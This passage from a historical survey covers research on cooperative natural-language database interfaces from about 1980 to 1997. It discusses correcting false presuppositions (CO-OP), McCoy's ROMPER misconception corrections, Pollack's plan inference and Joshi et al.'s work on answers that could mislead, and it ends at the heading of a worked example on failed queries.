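Damerau acknowledged in a footnote that the count left out one type of case. Warren Plath, another member of the TQA team, had pointed out that an assumption can be false even when the search finds something. Plath's example was "In what zone are parcels 5 and 6 in ward 1, block 1?" If the database contains parcel 5, which is in zone R5, but no parcel 6, the system answers "R5", and the user may well conclude that both parcels are in that zone.

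CO-OP's check would not run here. The habit of checking strange answers, on which Damerau relied, would not catch the error either, because "R5" does not look strange. The error is therefore harder to notice than any of the six Damerau counted. Nobody knows how many such errors occurred at White Plains, because finding them would have meant going back through the successful answers and testing the assumptions behind each.

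Joshi and Kaplan agreed that this happens and said it also happens in subtler ways. In their example, a question about the salary of the youngest assistant professor presumes that there are at least two assistant professors. If there is only one, the system will report that person's salary, and the user will wrongly believe that it belongs to the youngest of several. They said such cases were under investigation.

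A system could handle Plath's case fairly simply by looking up each parcel separately and reporting any that is missing. Damerau objected that testing the assumptions of every question, not just the questions that fail, would add significantly to computing time. Printing more of what the search found would take less computing. When TQA listed addresses, it put the parcel number beside each one. If it did the same with zones, the reply would show R5 next to parcel 5 alone, and a careful reader would notice that parcel 6 was missing. But the user would still have to spot the mistake, and the extra output would not help with the assistant professor example.

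### Other field records

Later studies of interfaces in use did not settle how often people's assumptions were wrong. In *Studies in the Evaluation of a Domain-Independent Natural Language Query System*, Jarke, Krause and Vassiliou (1984) found no formal study of the performance of INTELLECT, which they called the only commercially successful interface so far. INTELLECT should have been the best source, because it had paying customers and a presumption check. Their own study covered a different system, which teachers at a German school used to ask 7,278 questions about pupils' grades. One teacher typed 6,603 of them, so most of the evidence came from one person who knew the data well, as at White Plains.

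Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983), in *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, studied less expert users. They paid eight people to answer requests from New York University's business school about its alumni, using either English or the query language SQL, and logged 1,081 queries. They recognized that a fully correct query could still return nothing, but they classified errors by causes such as typing, misuse of the language and faults in the system. They did not count mistaken beliefs about the alumni separately, so their figures can't be compared with Damerau's.

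In *Natural language interfaces to databases*, Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990) still listed poor responses to problematic questions among the main failings of current systems. They recommended Kaplan's method for explaining empty results and said it would work equally well for queries in a formal language. They also noted how little anyone had published about testing these interfaces in practice, and warned that results from one group of users might not apply to another.

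## Explaining mistakes about kinds of things and their properties (1983–1989)

A user asks a naval database for the hull numbers of all destroyers with a mast height above 190. No destroyer has a mast that tall, so the correct answer is "none". A human expert might instead reply that every destroyer they know of has a mast height between 85 and 90, and then ask, "Were you thinking of the Aircraft-Carriers?"

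The exchange comes from Kathleen McCoy's *Correcting Object-Related Misconceptions* (1984). McCoy was a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, where Kaplan had built CO-OP. She had begun this work with *Correcting misconceptions* (1983).

CO-OP's kind of correction would not help much here. The database contains destroyers, but none with masts that tall, so "I don't know of any destroyers with a mast height above 190" is just a longer way of saying "none". The user might try again with 180, then 170, and get the same reply each time. The expert's reply gives the real range, so the user can stop guessing, and it suggests how the user went wrong.

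In the transcripts that McCoy studied, people who corrected an important mistake often denied it, said what was true, and justified the correction. The justification often addressed the reasoning that might have led to the mistake. A program with the right facts can easily do the first two. Justifying the correction looks much harder because people can be wrong for many reasons, but McCoy found that the experts' justifications followed a few patterns. She argued that a program could choose between these patterns by looking at how its knowledge was organized, whatever the subject.

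The knowledge base consists of a taxonomy, with whales under mammals and destroyers under ships, and a list of properties for each object. A user can therefore put an object in the wrong class or give it a property it lacks. McCoy described three patterns of correction for each kind of mistake.

### The wrong class

In McCoy's example, a student thinks that a whale is a fish. The teacher grants that whales have fins and live in the water, then explains that they are mammals because they are warm-blooded and feed their young with milk. The concession is useful because the student is right about the fins and the water, and might doubt those facts after a flat denial.

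Sometimes the object resembles another member of the class rather than the class as a whole. For example, a pupil in a biology lesson thinks that a tomato is a vegetable. The teacher says it is a fruit, and suggests that the pupil was thinking of how tomatoes grow in the vegetable garden alongside lettuce and green beans. The teacher explains that a tomato is the ripened ovary of a seed plant. Tomatoes and lettuce are both plants that people grow in vegetable gardens, but the pupil has wrongly concluded that they also belong together in botany.

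In other cases the expert can't tell where the mistake came from. The user may have heard something false, or reasoned in a way others can't reconstruct. For example, if a user asks whether a debenture is a secured bond, the system can only reply that it is an unsecured bond, with nothing backing it if the company defaults. If that answer doesn't satisfy the user, McCoy leaves it to them to continue the conversation.

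All of this assumes that the user understands the class and is wrong only about the object. Someone who thinks "fish" means any animal that lives in the sea would have no reason to change their mind after hearing about milk.

### The wrong property

A client tells a financial adviser that their savings are in a money market certificate so that they can withdraw the money right away. The adviser objects that a certificate ties the money up, and asks whether the client means a money market fund. Naming the fund matters because the client might otherwise keep confusing the two products. Similarly, a student who has mixed up whales and sharks and is told only that whales breathe through lungs may protest that the teacher just said they had gills.

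The user can also have the right object but confuse one property with another. Someone who asks where a whale's gills are is told that whales have no gills and breathe through lungs. The reply mentions breathing because gills and lungs are both used for it. If the source of the mistake can't be traced, the expert again only denies the mistaken belief and gives the facts. In McCoy's example, a caller believes that if she goes back to work, she will have to pay a penalty on a retirement account her husband opened, and the adviser tells her that there is no penalty.

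The same question can call for either kind of explanation. If a user asks for the interest rate on a stock, a system could reply that stocks don't have one and then ask whether the user was thinking of a bond, which does, or meant the dividend, which a stock pays instead. In *The Role of Perspective in Responding to Property Misconceptions* (1985), McCoy returns to the destroyers and changes the mast height from 190 to 3,500. The reply now asks whether the user was thinking of the ship's displacement, which makes sense because 3,500 is an absurd height for a mast but a plausible displacement for a destroyer.

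### How the program chooses

McCoy built these patterns into a program called ROMPER, which *The ROMPER System* (1986) introduced and *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions* (1988) described more fully. ROMPER, which dealt with financial securities, produced a formal outline of a reply, and another program, Mumble, turned it into English.

Besides its own knowledge base, ROMPER has a user model with the same structure, a taxonomy with properties, which holds what the system thinks the user believes. The program searches this model for something that could have led to the mistake. If the user has said that X is a Y, it makes up to three attempts at an explanation:

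1. If the user seems to think that X is similar to Y in general, it concedes the shared properties and then gives the ones that set X and Y apart.
2. Otherwise, if the user seems to think that X is similar to some particular Y, it concedes that likeness instead and explains why X still belongs elsewhere.
3. If it finds neither, it denies the mistake and gives the correct class.

When a user attributes the wrong property to an object, the system first looks for a similar object that has the property, then for a similar property that the object does have. If it finds neither, it again gives a plain correction.

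None of these tests is specific to whales or bonds, so the same rules should work for any subject that fits the taxonomy. Their fixed order is a weakness, though. If the user model lists bonds as similar to stocks, the program will always ask someone who wanted a stock's interest rate about bonds, and will never consider whether they meant dividends. McCoy had noted in 1984 that the user model alone might not distinguish the two confusions, and hoped that the recent topics of conversation would help.

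### Listing the mistakes in advance

Tutoring programs of the time mostly relied instead on a stored list of mistakes collected from students of the subject. Stevens, Collins and Goldin (1978), in *Diagnosing Students' Misconceptions in Causal Models*, did this for a program that taught the causes of rainfall. They gave eight people a questionnaire of 32 questions and found 16 distinct misconceptions in the answers. Six of the eight thought that air cools by touching something cold, such as a mountain, but the cooling that produces heavy rain happens because air rises and expands. The 16 misconceptions accounted for 58% of the wrong or missing answers, or 72% of the wrong answers alone.

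Stevens and colleagues expected further study to turn up more misconceptions about rainfall, but not an unmanageable number. McCoy objected that a program that relies on a list of misconceptions is "completely at a loss" when someone makes a mistake that isn't on it. Derek Sleeman had tried to avoid such lists by having a program infer a student's faulty algebra rules from the student's answers. McCoy thought this was a major improvement, but pointed out that the method didn't measure how likely an inferred rule was or show how to correct it.

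ROMPER can respond to mistakes that nobody has anticipated, but only if they concern an object's class or properties. The belief about cold mountains concerns a causal process, which has no obvious place in a taxonomy of objects. The list also contains evidence of the mistakes people really make, and a teacher who knows that most students have the same wrong idea about cooling can look out for it. ROMPER has no such evidence and can only identify which confusions are possible given the way its knowledge is arranged.

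### How the conversation changes the correction

Nearly all of ROMPER's tests depend on whether two things are similar, which can change with the conversation. McCoy gives two examples involving Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, and money market certificates, which are short-term deposits at a bank. In the first, a caller wonders about moving savings from certificates into Treasury bills, and the adviser says the two are "almost identical". In the second, a caller who wants government securities assumes that certificates will do, and the adviser says they are "two very different things". Both advisers are right, because the two are much the same as places to keep savings for a few months, but only Treasury bills are issued by the government.

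Many programs of the period measured similarity by distance in the taxonomy, which gives the same result in every conversation. McCoy instead used a formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which compares the properties that two things share with those they don't:

`s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)`

A and B are the properties of the two objects. The first term covers the properties they share, and the other two cover the properties only one of them has. The function f adds up the importance of each property, and θ, α and β weight the three terms. McCoy set all three weights to 1 and let the importance of the properties vary with the conversation.

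A property's importance comes from what McCoy called a perspective, a list of properties that each have a weight between 0 and 1. Earlier researchers had treated a perspective as a choice of one class for the object. On that account, a building discussed as a work of architecture has no number of bedrooms, because that property belongs to homes. McCoy's version makes the number of bedrooms less important without removing it, so mentioning it would be off topic but still make sense. In McCoy's version, one perspective also applies to every object under discussion, whatever its class.

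The example that McCoy works through has three securities and two perspectives. The last two columns of the table give the weights.

| Property | Treasury bill | Money market certificate | Treasury bond | As savings | By issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | 3 months | 3 months | 7 years | 1 | 0 |
| Denominations | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | High | Medium | High | 0.5 | 1 |
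| Issuer | US government | Commercial bank | US government | 0 | 1 |
| Sold by | Federal Reserve | Commercial bank | Federal Reserve | 0 | 0.5 |
| Early withdrawal penalty | None | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

A user who wants to save a small amount for a short time asks what the penalty is on a Treasury bill. There isn't one, so the program looks for a similar security that does have a penalty. Under the savings perspective, the bill and the money market certificate share their maturity and denominations, together worth 2 points, and differ in safety, worth 0.5, so their similarity is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The bill and the bond share only their safety, so their similarity is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The program counts anything above zero as similar, so it replies that Treasury bills have no penalty and asks whether the user was thinking of money market certificates.

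Another user says that safety is very important and that they would like something from the government, then asks the same question. Under the issuer perspective, the bill and the certificate share none of the properties that count, and their similarity score is −2.5. The bill and the bond share all three, and their score is 2.5. This time the program asks whether the user was thinking of a Treasury bond.

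McCoy's calculations subtract each difference once. The formula as written would subtract it twice, since each security has a value that the other lacks, but the program would still pick the same security.

The perspective also determines which kind of explanation the program gives. McCoy imagines one perspective for animals' bodies and another for how ordinary people see animals. Under the first, whales resemble fish in general, so the explanation begins with fins. Under the second, whales stand out as large and frightening, like sharks but unlike most fish, so the explanation begins with sharks.

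This is an appealing account of why the same mistake can deserve different corrections, but ROMPER automated only part of it. An expert in the subject had to write the perspectives in advance, so the system still needed a list, though of viewpoints rather than mistakes. ROMPER also received the applicable perspective as input instead of working it out from the conversation. McCoy suggested that the user's goal and the things already mentioned would be good clues, but left open when a perspective changes and how long it lasts. McCoy offered the weights as reasonable values and did not derive them from data, so the example shows that the method can produce both replies, but not that real advisers weigh properties this way.

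### Who is mistaken

Whenever the user and the system disagree, ROMPER assumes that the user is wrong. In 1984 McCoy limited this assumption to the first attempt at a correction, which leaves room for the user to argue afterwards. But the program had no way to accept that the user was right. According to McCoy, the user model never contains more information than the system's knowledge base, because the system is supposed to be the expert. If a user knows something that the system doesn't, ROMPER can therefore only treat it as a false belief.

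Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986), in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, acknowledged that "the user may hold the correct belief", but thought the important thing was to point out the disagreement so that both sides could interpret the conversation correctly. This is a good reason to tell a user that the database has no destroyer with a mast above 90, but a weaker reason to tell them that they have confused destroyers with aircraft carriers. If the navy has just commissioned an unusually tall destroyer and nobody has entered it, CO-OP's "I don't know of any" is still true, but the suggestion that the user is confused is wrong and may persuade someone who had the facts right.

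People can classify the same thing differently without either being wrong. A biology teacher may call a tomato a fruit while a cook calls it a vegetable, and a system with a single taxonomy would wrongly correct one of them.

In *Recognizing and Responding to Plan-Oriented Misconceptions* (1988), Quilici, Dyer and Flowers took a more cautious approach to mistakes about how to reach a goal. Their program treated a user's belief as mistaken only if it found a reason not to share it, such as a contrary belief of its own. If it found none, it could adopt the user's belief. This keeps the system from wrongly correcting users when its knowledge has gaps, but not when its knowledge contains errors, which is a serious limitation for today's language models, whose fact-checking is often unreliable.

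### Guessing what the user thinks

ROMPER also needs a roughly accurate user model. In 1984 McCoy expected a system to start from a model of a typical user and adjust it during the conversation. By 1988 ROMPER took the model as given, and building one was a separate problem.

A wrong guess does fairly little harm because the replies phrase it as a question. A user who is asked "Were you thinking of Money Market Certificates?" can say no, and has still learned that Treasury bills carry no penalty. A wrong guess about a whole line of reasoning is more annoying, because the user has to read a rebuttal of an argument they never made.

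In *The Correction Machine*, Quilici (1989) proposed a way around the problem for people learning to use a computer. The program explains why it doesn't share the user's mistaken belief, rather than working out why the user holds it, so it doesn't need a good model of the user. Such a program could still give much of McCoy's whale reply, because its own knowledge is enough to say that whales are mammals, breathe through lungs and produce milk. It would need the user model only to choose what to concede, such as the fins or the likeness to sharks, and could leave out the concession if the model were poor.

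ROMPER is also built on the assumption that the mistake matters. McCoy notes that a system might ignore a mistake that is unimportant to the task, or correct it more briefly. Stalnaker's partygoer makes the same judgment in letting the remark about the martini pass. ROMPER always tries to produce the full explanation, so something else must determine whether the user needs one.

### The evidence for the patterns

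The patterns came from several sets of transcripts. In some, people talked to what they believed was an expert system, and in others they talked to another person to get something done. The subjects varied widely, which somewhat supports the claim that the patterns don't depend on the subject. But McCoy used the transcripts as "a source of intuitions" and did not claim that the set of patterns was complete. The 1988 paper reports that a few patterns covered "a large number" of the corrections, but it doesn't give the number or the share that did not fit, whereas the rainfall study's 58% shows how much its list missed. The dialogues in McCoy's papers are illustrations rather than extracts from the transcripts.

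Transcripts can show how experts respond to mistakes, but not whether those responses work. None of McCoy's papers from 1984 to 1988 reports showing the corrections to users, so they provide no evidence that people believed an explanation more readily, or remembered it better, than a plain "No, they are mammals."

Psychologists later devised experiments that could test part of McCoy's idea. Rich, Van Loon and colleagues, in *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions* (2017), gave people either a bare refutation of a misconception or a refutation with a supporting explanation, and asked how much they believed the correction. Finding out whether the user model is worth building would also require comparing explanations that address the person's own reasoning with equally good ones that don't.

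### Noticing that there is a mistake

ROMPER starts work only after something else has identified the user's mistake. That is easy when a user says, "I thought whales were fish," but harder when the user only enters a query. The database can show that all its destroyers have masts between 85 and 90, but a user who asks for masts above 92 may have no false belief and may just want to know whether there are any. A program would need information about which heights are impossible for a destroyer, not just which are absent from the records. Mays had raised the same difficulty about undergraduates who teach.

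Finin, Joshi and Webber considered this the main thing missing from McCoy's system, and gave an example in which the mistake is even less explicit. A user says they want to buy corporate bonds and asks, "Should I get preferred?" Preferred stock resembles a bond because both make regular fixed payments, but the company has no legal obligation to pay preferred stockholders, and the stock makes its holder a part owner. ROMPER's patterns are well suited to explaining this confusion, but the user never said that preferred stock is a kind of bond. To detect that belief, a system must recognize that the question is a step towards the user's stated goal of buying bonds, and work out what the user would have to believe for that step to make sense.

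## Mistaken plans and answers that mislead (1982–1992)

A system has to infer the plan behind the question "Should I get preferred?" to detect what is wrong with it. James Allen and Raymond Perrault had shown around 1980 how a program could infer people's plans from what they said, a task called plan recognition. Allen's program played the attendant at a train station's information booth. Someone who asks when a train leaves probably wants to board it, and boarding also requires knowing the track, so the program could add the track number to its answer. One of its rules was that a person who wants something to be true may intend an action that requires it.

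Unlike travellers at a booth, people who want advice often don't know what they need. Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982), in *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, analysed transcripts of a radio talk show whose callers asked an expert about their finances. They found that these conversations were best described as negotiations. They argued that a program giving advice must therefore let the user direct the conversation, and must consider the user's goals and expectations when interpreting remarks and replying.

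The 1986 survey by Finin, Joshi and Webber, *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, gives an example of why a user's goals matter. A user asks for the combination of the printer room lock, and the reply is that the door is open. The user wanted to get into the room, and the combination would only have delayed them.

### Plans that will not work

Allen's program assumed that the user believed the same facts about what each action requires and achieves as it used itself, which made it hard to recognize a plan based on a mistake. Pollack dropped this assumption in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), which treats a plan as a state of mind. Suppose someone believes that Kathy is in the hospital and intends to phone there to ask how she is feeling. If Kathy has already gone home, the call won't achieve this, but the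 caller still has a plan.

Pollack defines having a plan as holding three beliefs and three matching intentions. The person believes that they can carry out each action, that the actions will achieve the goal, and that each action plays a part. They also intend to carry out the actions, to achieve the goal by doing so, and for each action to play its part. The beliefs can be false, so a system can attribute a plan to a user, compare the user's beliefs with its own information, and correct any that differ.

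In Pollack's main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. The plan has one step, and the user believes that they can set the permissions this way, that they can stop Tom from reading the file, and that the first will accomplish the second. The reply depends on which of these beliefs the system considers false.

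| Belief the system considers false | Content of the reply |
|---|---|
| The user can set these permissions | Nobody can set them that way, but moving the file to a password-protected directory will keep Tom out |
| The user can set these permissions, and can keep Tom out | Neither is possible |
| Setting these permissions will keep Tom out | The command, with a warning that it won't stop Tom, because file permissions don't apply to the system manager |
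| The user can set these permissions, and doing so will keep Tom out | Nobody can set them that way, and they wouldn't stop Tom anyway |
| None | The command |

Three beliefs that can each be true or false make eight combinations, but one is impossible, because if the user can set the permissions, and setting them keeps Tom out, then the user can keep Tom out.

In the third row, the user asked for a command. A system that printed only the command would have answered correctly, but it would have left the user thinking that Tom could no longer read the file.

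### Finding the belief to correct

To explain why the plan will fail, the system must also work out which facts the user is missing. The system's rule is that restricting a file to a group keeps out anyone who is neither in the group nor the system manager. Tom is the system manager. A user who knows this rule but not Tom's job needs to be told that Tom is the system manager. A user who knows Tom's job, but not that the system manager can read every file, needs to be told that permissions don't apply to system managers. A user who knows neither fact needs to be told both.

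Pollack's program can produce each of these explanations. It can attribute to the user its own rule and the belief that Tom meets both conditions, or it can attribute a version of the rule with one condition missing. It never attributes a belief if it has evidence that the user believes the opposite. So it can't use the first explanation if it has evidence that the user knows Tom's job.

Pollack's program generates possible mistakes by making small changes to its own rules. This partly fills a gap in McCoy's system, which could explain a mistake only after something else had identified it. Pollack also allowed for additional rules encoding typical misconceptions, so a designer could still use a list of mistakes collected from real users.

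Sometimes the system can't find a belief that would make sense of a plan. Pollack imagines someone who says they want to talk to Kathy, so they need to find out how to stand on their head. A reasonable reply is "Huh?" Pollack calls such a question incoherent, because the listener can't tell why the speaker expects the plan to work, and so can't explain what is wrong with it. The question about the mail file is also incoherent if the user knows that Tom is a faculty member, since the new permissions would plainly let Tom in.

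Pollack's rules don't quite guarantee this result, however, because the program may remove either condition from its rule about permissions. If it removes the condition about group membership, it can attribute to the user the strange belief that restricting a file to the faculty keeps out everyone except the system manager, even the faculty. That belief would account for the question, so the program also needs a way to reject far-fetched explanations.

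Pollack tested the model in SPIRIT, a small program that answered questions about computer mail but handled only a few key examples. It couldn't determine which facts were most relevant, so it always gave the fullest answer it could. Like ROMPER, it assumed it was right whenever it disagreed with the user. Pollack thought this reasonable for a question-answering system, but not for systems that hold more general conversations.

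### True answers that create false beliefs

A true answer can also mislead someone who had no false belief. Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, in *Preventing False Inferences* (1984), aimed to make systems anticipate this. Joshi had proposed a stricter version of Grice's maxim of Quality in 1982. Under this version, if what speakers plan to say may imply something they believe is false, they must add information to block the implication.

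Suppose a user asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but unlike most associate professors, he doesn't have tenure. A plain "yes" is true, but the user will probably assume that Sam has tenure, because people treat a case as typical unless they have a reason not to. The system should therefore reply, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." To produce this reply, it checks whether the user could combine its planned answer with a general rule, such as that most associate professors have tenure, and reach a conclusion that contradicts its data.

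The same reasoning applies to instructions. A new user of a mail program has just read all their messages and asks how to exit. Pressing the return key will work now, but at other times the user has to type QUIT. If the system mentions only the return key, the user will probably assume that it always works. A better reply explains that the return key works because the user has finished reading, and that QUIT works in all cases.

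The 1986 survey describes further ways in which a true answer can mislead:

- A user asks for the printer room combination, and the answer is 8-9-8. People expect combinations to stay the same, so the system should mention that Ira changes this one every week.
- A user asks which ships have a doctor on board, and the system lists their names. This suggests that other ships have no doctor. If every ship has one, the system should answer "all of them".
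- A user asks what salary a job pays, and the answer is that there isn't one. The user may reject the job as unpaid, although it pays a 20% commission on sales.

CO-OP's check would not help in the ship example, because the false belief comes entirely from the form of the answer. The user's question contains no false assumption to correct, and the search returns every ship, so there is no empty result to explain.

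### What an expert should add

An omission can mislead in the same way. *Living Up to Expectations*, a companion paper by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel from the same year, deals with questions about how to achieve a goal. People expect an expert to mention a better option if there is one, so they take silence to mean that there isn't. The paper describes this as a conversational version of Reiter's closed-world assumption, with the expert's silence taking the place of a missing database record.

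The paper writes these expectations in the form

`RBQB(RB[P] ⇒ likely(i, Sc))`

R is the system and Q is the user, so RB means "the system believes" and QB means "the user believes". Sc is the current state of affairs, and i is the act of telling the user P. The formula means that the system believes the user believes the system would probably say P if it knew P. If P is true and the system doesn't say so, the user will conclude that P is false.

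The main example concerns a student who wants to drop the course CIS577. The student's stated goal is to leave the course, but the intended goal is probably to avoid failing it. Suppose that the student asks on November 20. The system would work out its reply as follows:

1. It checks the conditions for dropping a course. The student must be on the course, and the date must be before November 16. The date is too late, so the direct answer is no.
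2. It looks for another action that is still available and would prevent the student from failing. Students can become auditors, who attend a course without taking it for credit, until December 1.
3. It considers what the student would conclude from a plain "no". The student expects an expert to mention any alternative, and would wrongly conclude that there is none.
4. It therefore replies that the student can't drop CIS577 but can change to auditing it.

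If no alternative were available, the system would still need to say more than "no", because the student wouldn't know whether it had considered other options. It should say that nothing the student can do will prevent failure. It can also explain that the student could have dropped the course before the deadline.

Joshi and colleagues list several other cases in which the direct answer needs an addition:

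- The student can drop the course but will still fail, because the record will show a withdrawal while failing. The system should say so, and mention any action that would work.
- Dropping the course will work, but there is a better way, such as taking an "incomplete" and finishing the work later. The system should describe it and say that it is better.
- Nothing the student can do will work, but an event outside the student's control would. The system should mention the event and say if it is unlikely. If the event would make some further action possible, the system should mention that too.

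If dropping the course is the only way to avoid failing, the system may say so, but this is optional.

When the system recommends a better way, it also has to make clear that it is answering a different question from the one asked. In the paper's example, someone asks how to get to Marsh Creek on the expressway, but Route 30 is faster. If the system gives directions for Route 30 without saying so, the person may think they are directions for the expressway.

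The hardest part of applying these rules is deciding what counts as better. Taking an incomplete saves the work the student has already done, but a student with too many courses may prefer to be rid of this one. Joshi and colleagues suggest comparing options by their simplicity, side effects and chance of success, but leave the question of how to weigh these against each other to future research.

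### The cost of inferring goals, and the risk of getting them wrong

A single answer can suggest any number of false conclusions, so checking for all of them would take far too much computation. Joshi and colleagues therefore proposed that a system should consider only the knowledge it was already using to answer the question. On their account, the system mentions tenure in its reply about Sam, rather than some other unusual fact, because tenure is already in focus.

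They argued that this part of the system's knowledge would often contain what it needed. Someone who counts the A grades in CIS500 must first find out whether the course ran, so correcting the assumption that it did requires no extra information. This is plausible for a person, but a database can return an empty list of grades without checking that the course ran, as in Kaplan's exchange, so CO-OP had to search again. Joshi and colleagues also admitted that they had not yet specified precisely what was in focus. Two years later, Finin, Joshi and Webber still thought researchers had to show that a system could limit its reasoning in a principled way.

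The other proposal for reducing the computation was to do much of the reasoning in advance. Designers would turn the rules about CIS577 into a fixed series of tests: whether the student could drop the course, whether that would prevent a fail, and whether there was a better option. The system would assume that every user had the highest expectations, so it wouldn't have to work out what each one expected. This would save computing time but make many answers longer than necessary. Joshi and colleagues noted that a system could shorten them afterwards, but didn't discuss how.

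Neither proposal helps a system identify the right goal. Joshi and colleagues assumed that it could. A system might infer that a student wants to drop CIS577 for fear of failing, when the real reason is a new job. The rules from Joshi and colleagues limit the harm from such a mistake, because the reply must always address the stated goal truthfully. The student would still learn that the deadline had passed, and could ignore the advice about auditing. Pollack's example avoids most of the problem because the user says that the goal is to keep Tom out.

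Konolige and Pollack, in *Ascribing Plans to Agents* (1989), treated wrong guesses as unavoidable. They described plan recognition as "inherently defeasible", meaning that new information can overturn its conclusions. Their method represents the arguments for and against each possible plan, so a system can give reasons for choosing one over another. This makes a guess easier to revise, but the system still needs evidence of the user's real goal, and a short question may not provide any. Asking the user would often take less work than a long chain of inference, and it fits the finding from the radio show that people work out what they want as they talk.

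### Combining everything in one reply

By the late 1980s, researchers had separate methods for correcting false presuppositions, explaining misconceptions about objects and repairing faulty plans. A helpful reply often has to do several of these at once. Brant Cheikes, a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, set out to build a system that could combine the methods.

Cheikes (1989), in *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, counts a reply as cooperative if it is both informative, meaning it helps the user achieve their goal, and non-misleading, meaning it doesn't encourage false conclusions. Cheikes adapts an example from Grice, in which someone carrying an empty gasoline can asks for the nearest gas station. Directing them to the nearest station meets neither condition if that station is closed.

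Cheikes and Webber (1989), in *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation*, studied emails between Unix users and consultants at Berkeley. One user wanted to send mail to a machine called ucb-euler and asked whether there was a network link to it. The consultant never said "yes" but gave the address format to use, which implied that there was a link.

Cheikes and Webber concluded that a system should first collect everything it might usefully say, then rate each item and choose among them. It might leave out an item because another part of the reply already implies it, because a correction is more important, or because the reply would be too long. It should then review its choices, a step they called "reflection", because one piece of information can create a need for another.

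They illustrate it with a user who reports that a laser printer is down again and asks for Ira's office phone number. The system infers that the user plans to phone Ira to get the printer fixed. Ira is out, so the plan will fail, and the system decides to say so. On reflection, it finds that the user still has no way to get the printer fixed, so it forms a new plan, phoning Dawn. Reflecting again, it finds that the user won't know why they should phone Dawn, so it adds that Dawn may be able to fix the printer or can page Ira.

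The final reply contains a correction, an alternative and a reason for it, but omits Ira's office number, which is the only thing the user asked for. Leaving it out is sensible if the system has guessed the user's goal correctly. But if the user wanted to leave Ira a message, the reply is less useful than a plain answer. Under Joshi and colleagues' rule of always addressing the stated goal, the system would have included the number, which would have added a few words and protected the user against a wrong guess.

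Cheikes originally planned to combine the existing methods as modules that shared a common workspace, but concluded in *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals* (1992) that this would not work because the theories behind the methods were incompatible. Earlier researchers had mostly identified a pattern of helpful answers and then written a program to reproduce it. Cheikes thought a system should instead start from its own goals in the conversation and plan a reply to achieve them. The dissertation outlines such a system and works through two replies in detail, one correcting a false presumption of the kind CO-OP handled and the other answering a question about sending email.

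## Failed database queries and their smallest failing part (1980–1997)

While some researchers worked on users' plans, others kept to the narrower problem CO-OP had raised of explaining why a query returns nothing. They extended Kaplan's method from English questions to formal queries, used the database's rules as explanations, and worked out how much computation it takes to find why a query failed.

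### Empty sets and impossible ones

CO-OP could report that no undergraduates taught courses, but it couldn't determine whether the university allowed them to. In 1980 Mays, who was also at Pennsylvania, distinguished extensional failures, which come from what the database happens to contain, from intensional failures, which come from how it is organized.

"Which faculty members teach CSE110?" fails extensionally if the department hasn't yet assigned anyone to the course. The system can simply reply that it doesn't know of anyone who teaches CSE110, and the user can ask again later. "Which faculty take courses?" fails intensionally, because the database links faculty to courses only through teaching and can't record a professor taking one. In Mays's paper, the system replies that it doesn't believe faculty can take courses, that faculty teach courses, and that students take them.

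The last two statements give the user alternatives to ask about. The program finds these alternatives by changing one part of the failed link at a time. If it keeps "faculty" and "courses" and looks for another relationship, it finds "teach". If it keeps "take" and "courses" and looks for another kind of person, it finds "students".

The two kinds of failure call for different replies because one lasts much longer than the other. Mays noted that a database's contents may change every hour, day or month, while its structure usually stays the same for many months or years. A user who is told only "none" about something impossible may keep checking for it, while one who is told that something is impossible when it just hasn't happened yet may never check again.

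A question can also combine two reasonable conditions that exclude each other. Only faculty advise students and only students take courses, so "Which teachers that advise students take courses?" asks for people who are both faculty and students. Mays proposed marking such groups as mutually exclusive so that a program could detect the conflict, but had implemented only the check for relationships and attributes that don't exist. In another of Mays's examples, a user asks for an average social security number. A computer can easily calculate one, but the user has misunderstood what the numbers are for.

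A user can also be mistaken about which values a field allows. Kao (1986), in *Turning Null Responses into Quality Responses*, imagines a user who thinks that E is the failing grade. The user asks whether anyone got an E in a course, and the system answers no. The user then asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers yes. It should have answered the first question by saying that E is not a grade.

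An intensional reply makes a stronger claim than "I don't know of any", so it does more damage when it is wrong. Some universities let their staff take courses. If the designers of the database didn't allow for this, the system will tell the user that staff can't take courses, when the database just has no way to record it.

### Formal queries

At about the same time as Kaplan, J. M. Janas was working on informative answers to queries written in a formal language rather than English. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) explains the method with the query "Which employees own red cars?" It has four conditions: X is an employee, X owns Y, Y is a car, and Y is red. If no employee owns a car of any color, the system should report that, not just that no employee owns a red one.

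Like Kaplan, Janas wanted the system to report the smallest parts of the query that fail. A query with n conditions has 2ⁿ − 2 parts, not counting the whole query and the empty one. A query with four conditions has 14 parts, and one with ten has 1,022.

Janas found two ways to test fewer parts. The first, which CO-OP also used, was to skip any part whose conditions don't connect. "X is an employee and Y is a red car" can fail only if there are no employees or no red cars, and the program tests for those separately anyway. This leaves 11 of the 14 parts to test. Skipping doesn't help when every condition describes the same thing, as in a search for an apartment by size, rent and location, because then the conditions in every part connect. The second way was to use integrity constraints, which are rules the database must always satisfy. If one constraint is that all cars are red, the program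 needn't test whether a car is red.

In 1984 Francisco Corella, working with Kaplan and two others, applied the idea to a bibliographic database that users searched by combining terms. Corella and Lewison (2009), in *A Brief Overview of Cooperative Answering*, recall that it didn't seem possible to infer any assumptions from such queries, since someone who searches for an author, a subject and a year may have no idea whether such a book exists. But it was clearly useful to explain a failed search by listing the smallest groups of terms that found nothing, and to suggest the largest groups that found something as queries to try next.

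Reporting the smallest failing part of a query avoids a difficulty in Kaplan's theory, which relies on inferring what users believe from what they ask. "Nothing matches these two terms together" is true and useful whatever the user believed. The method also works whether the query comes from a librarian, a program like CO-OP or, today, a language model.

### A worked example

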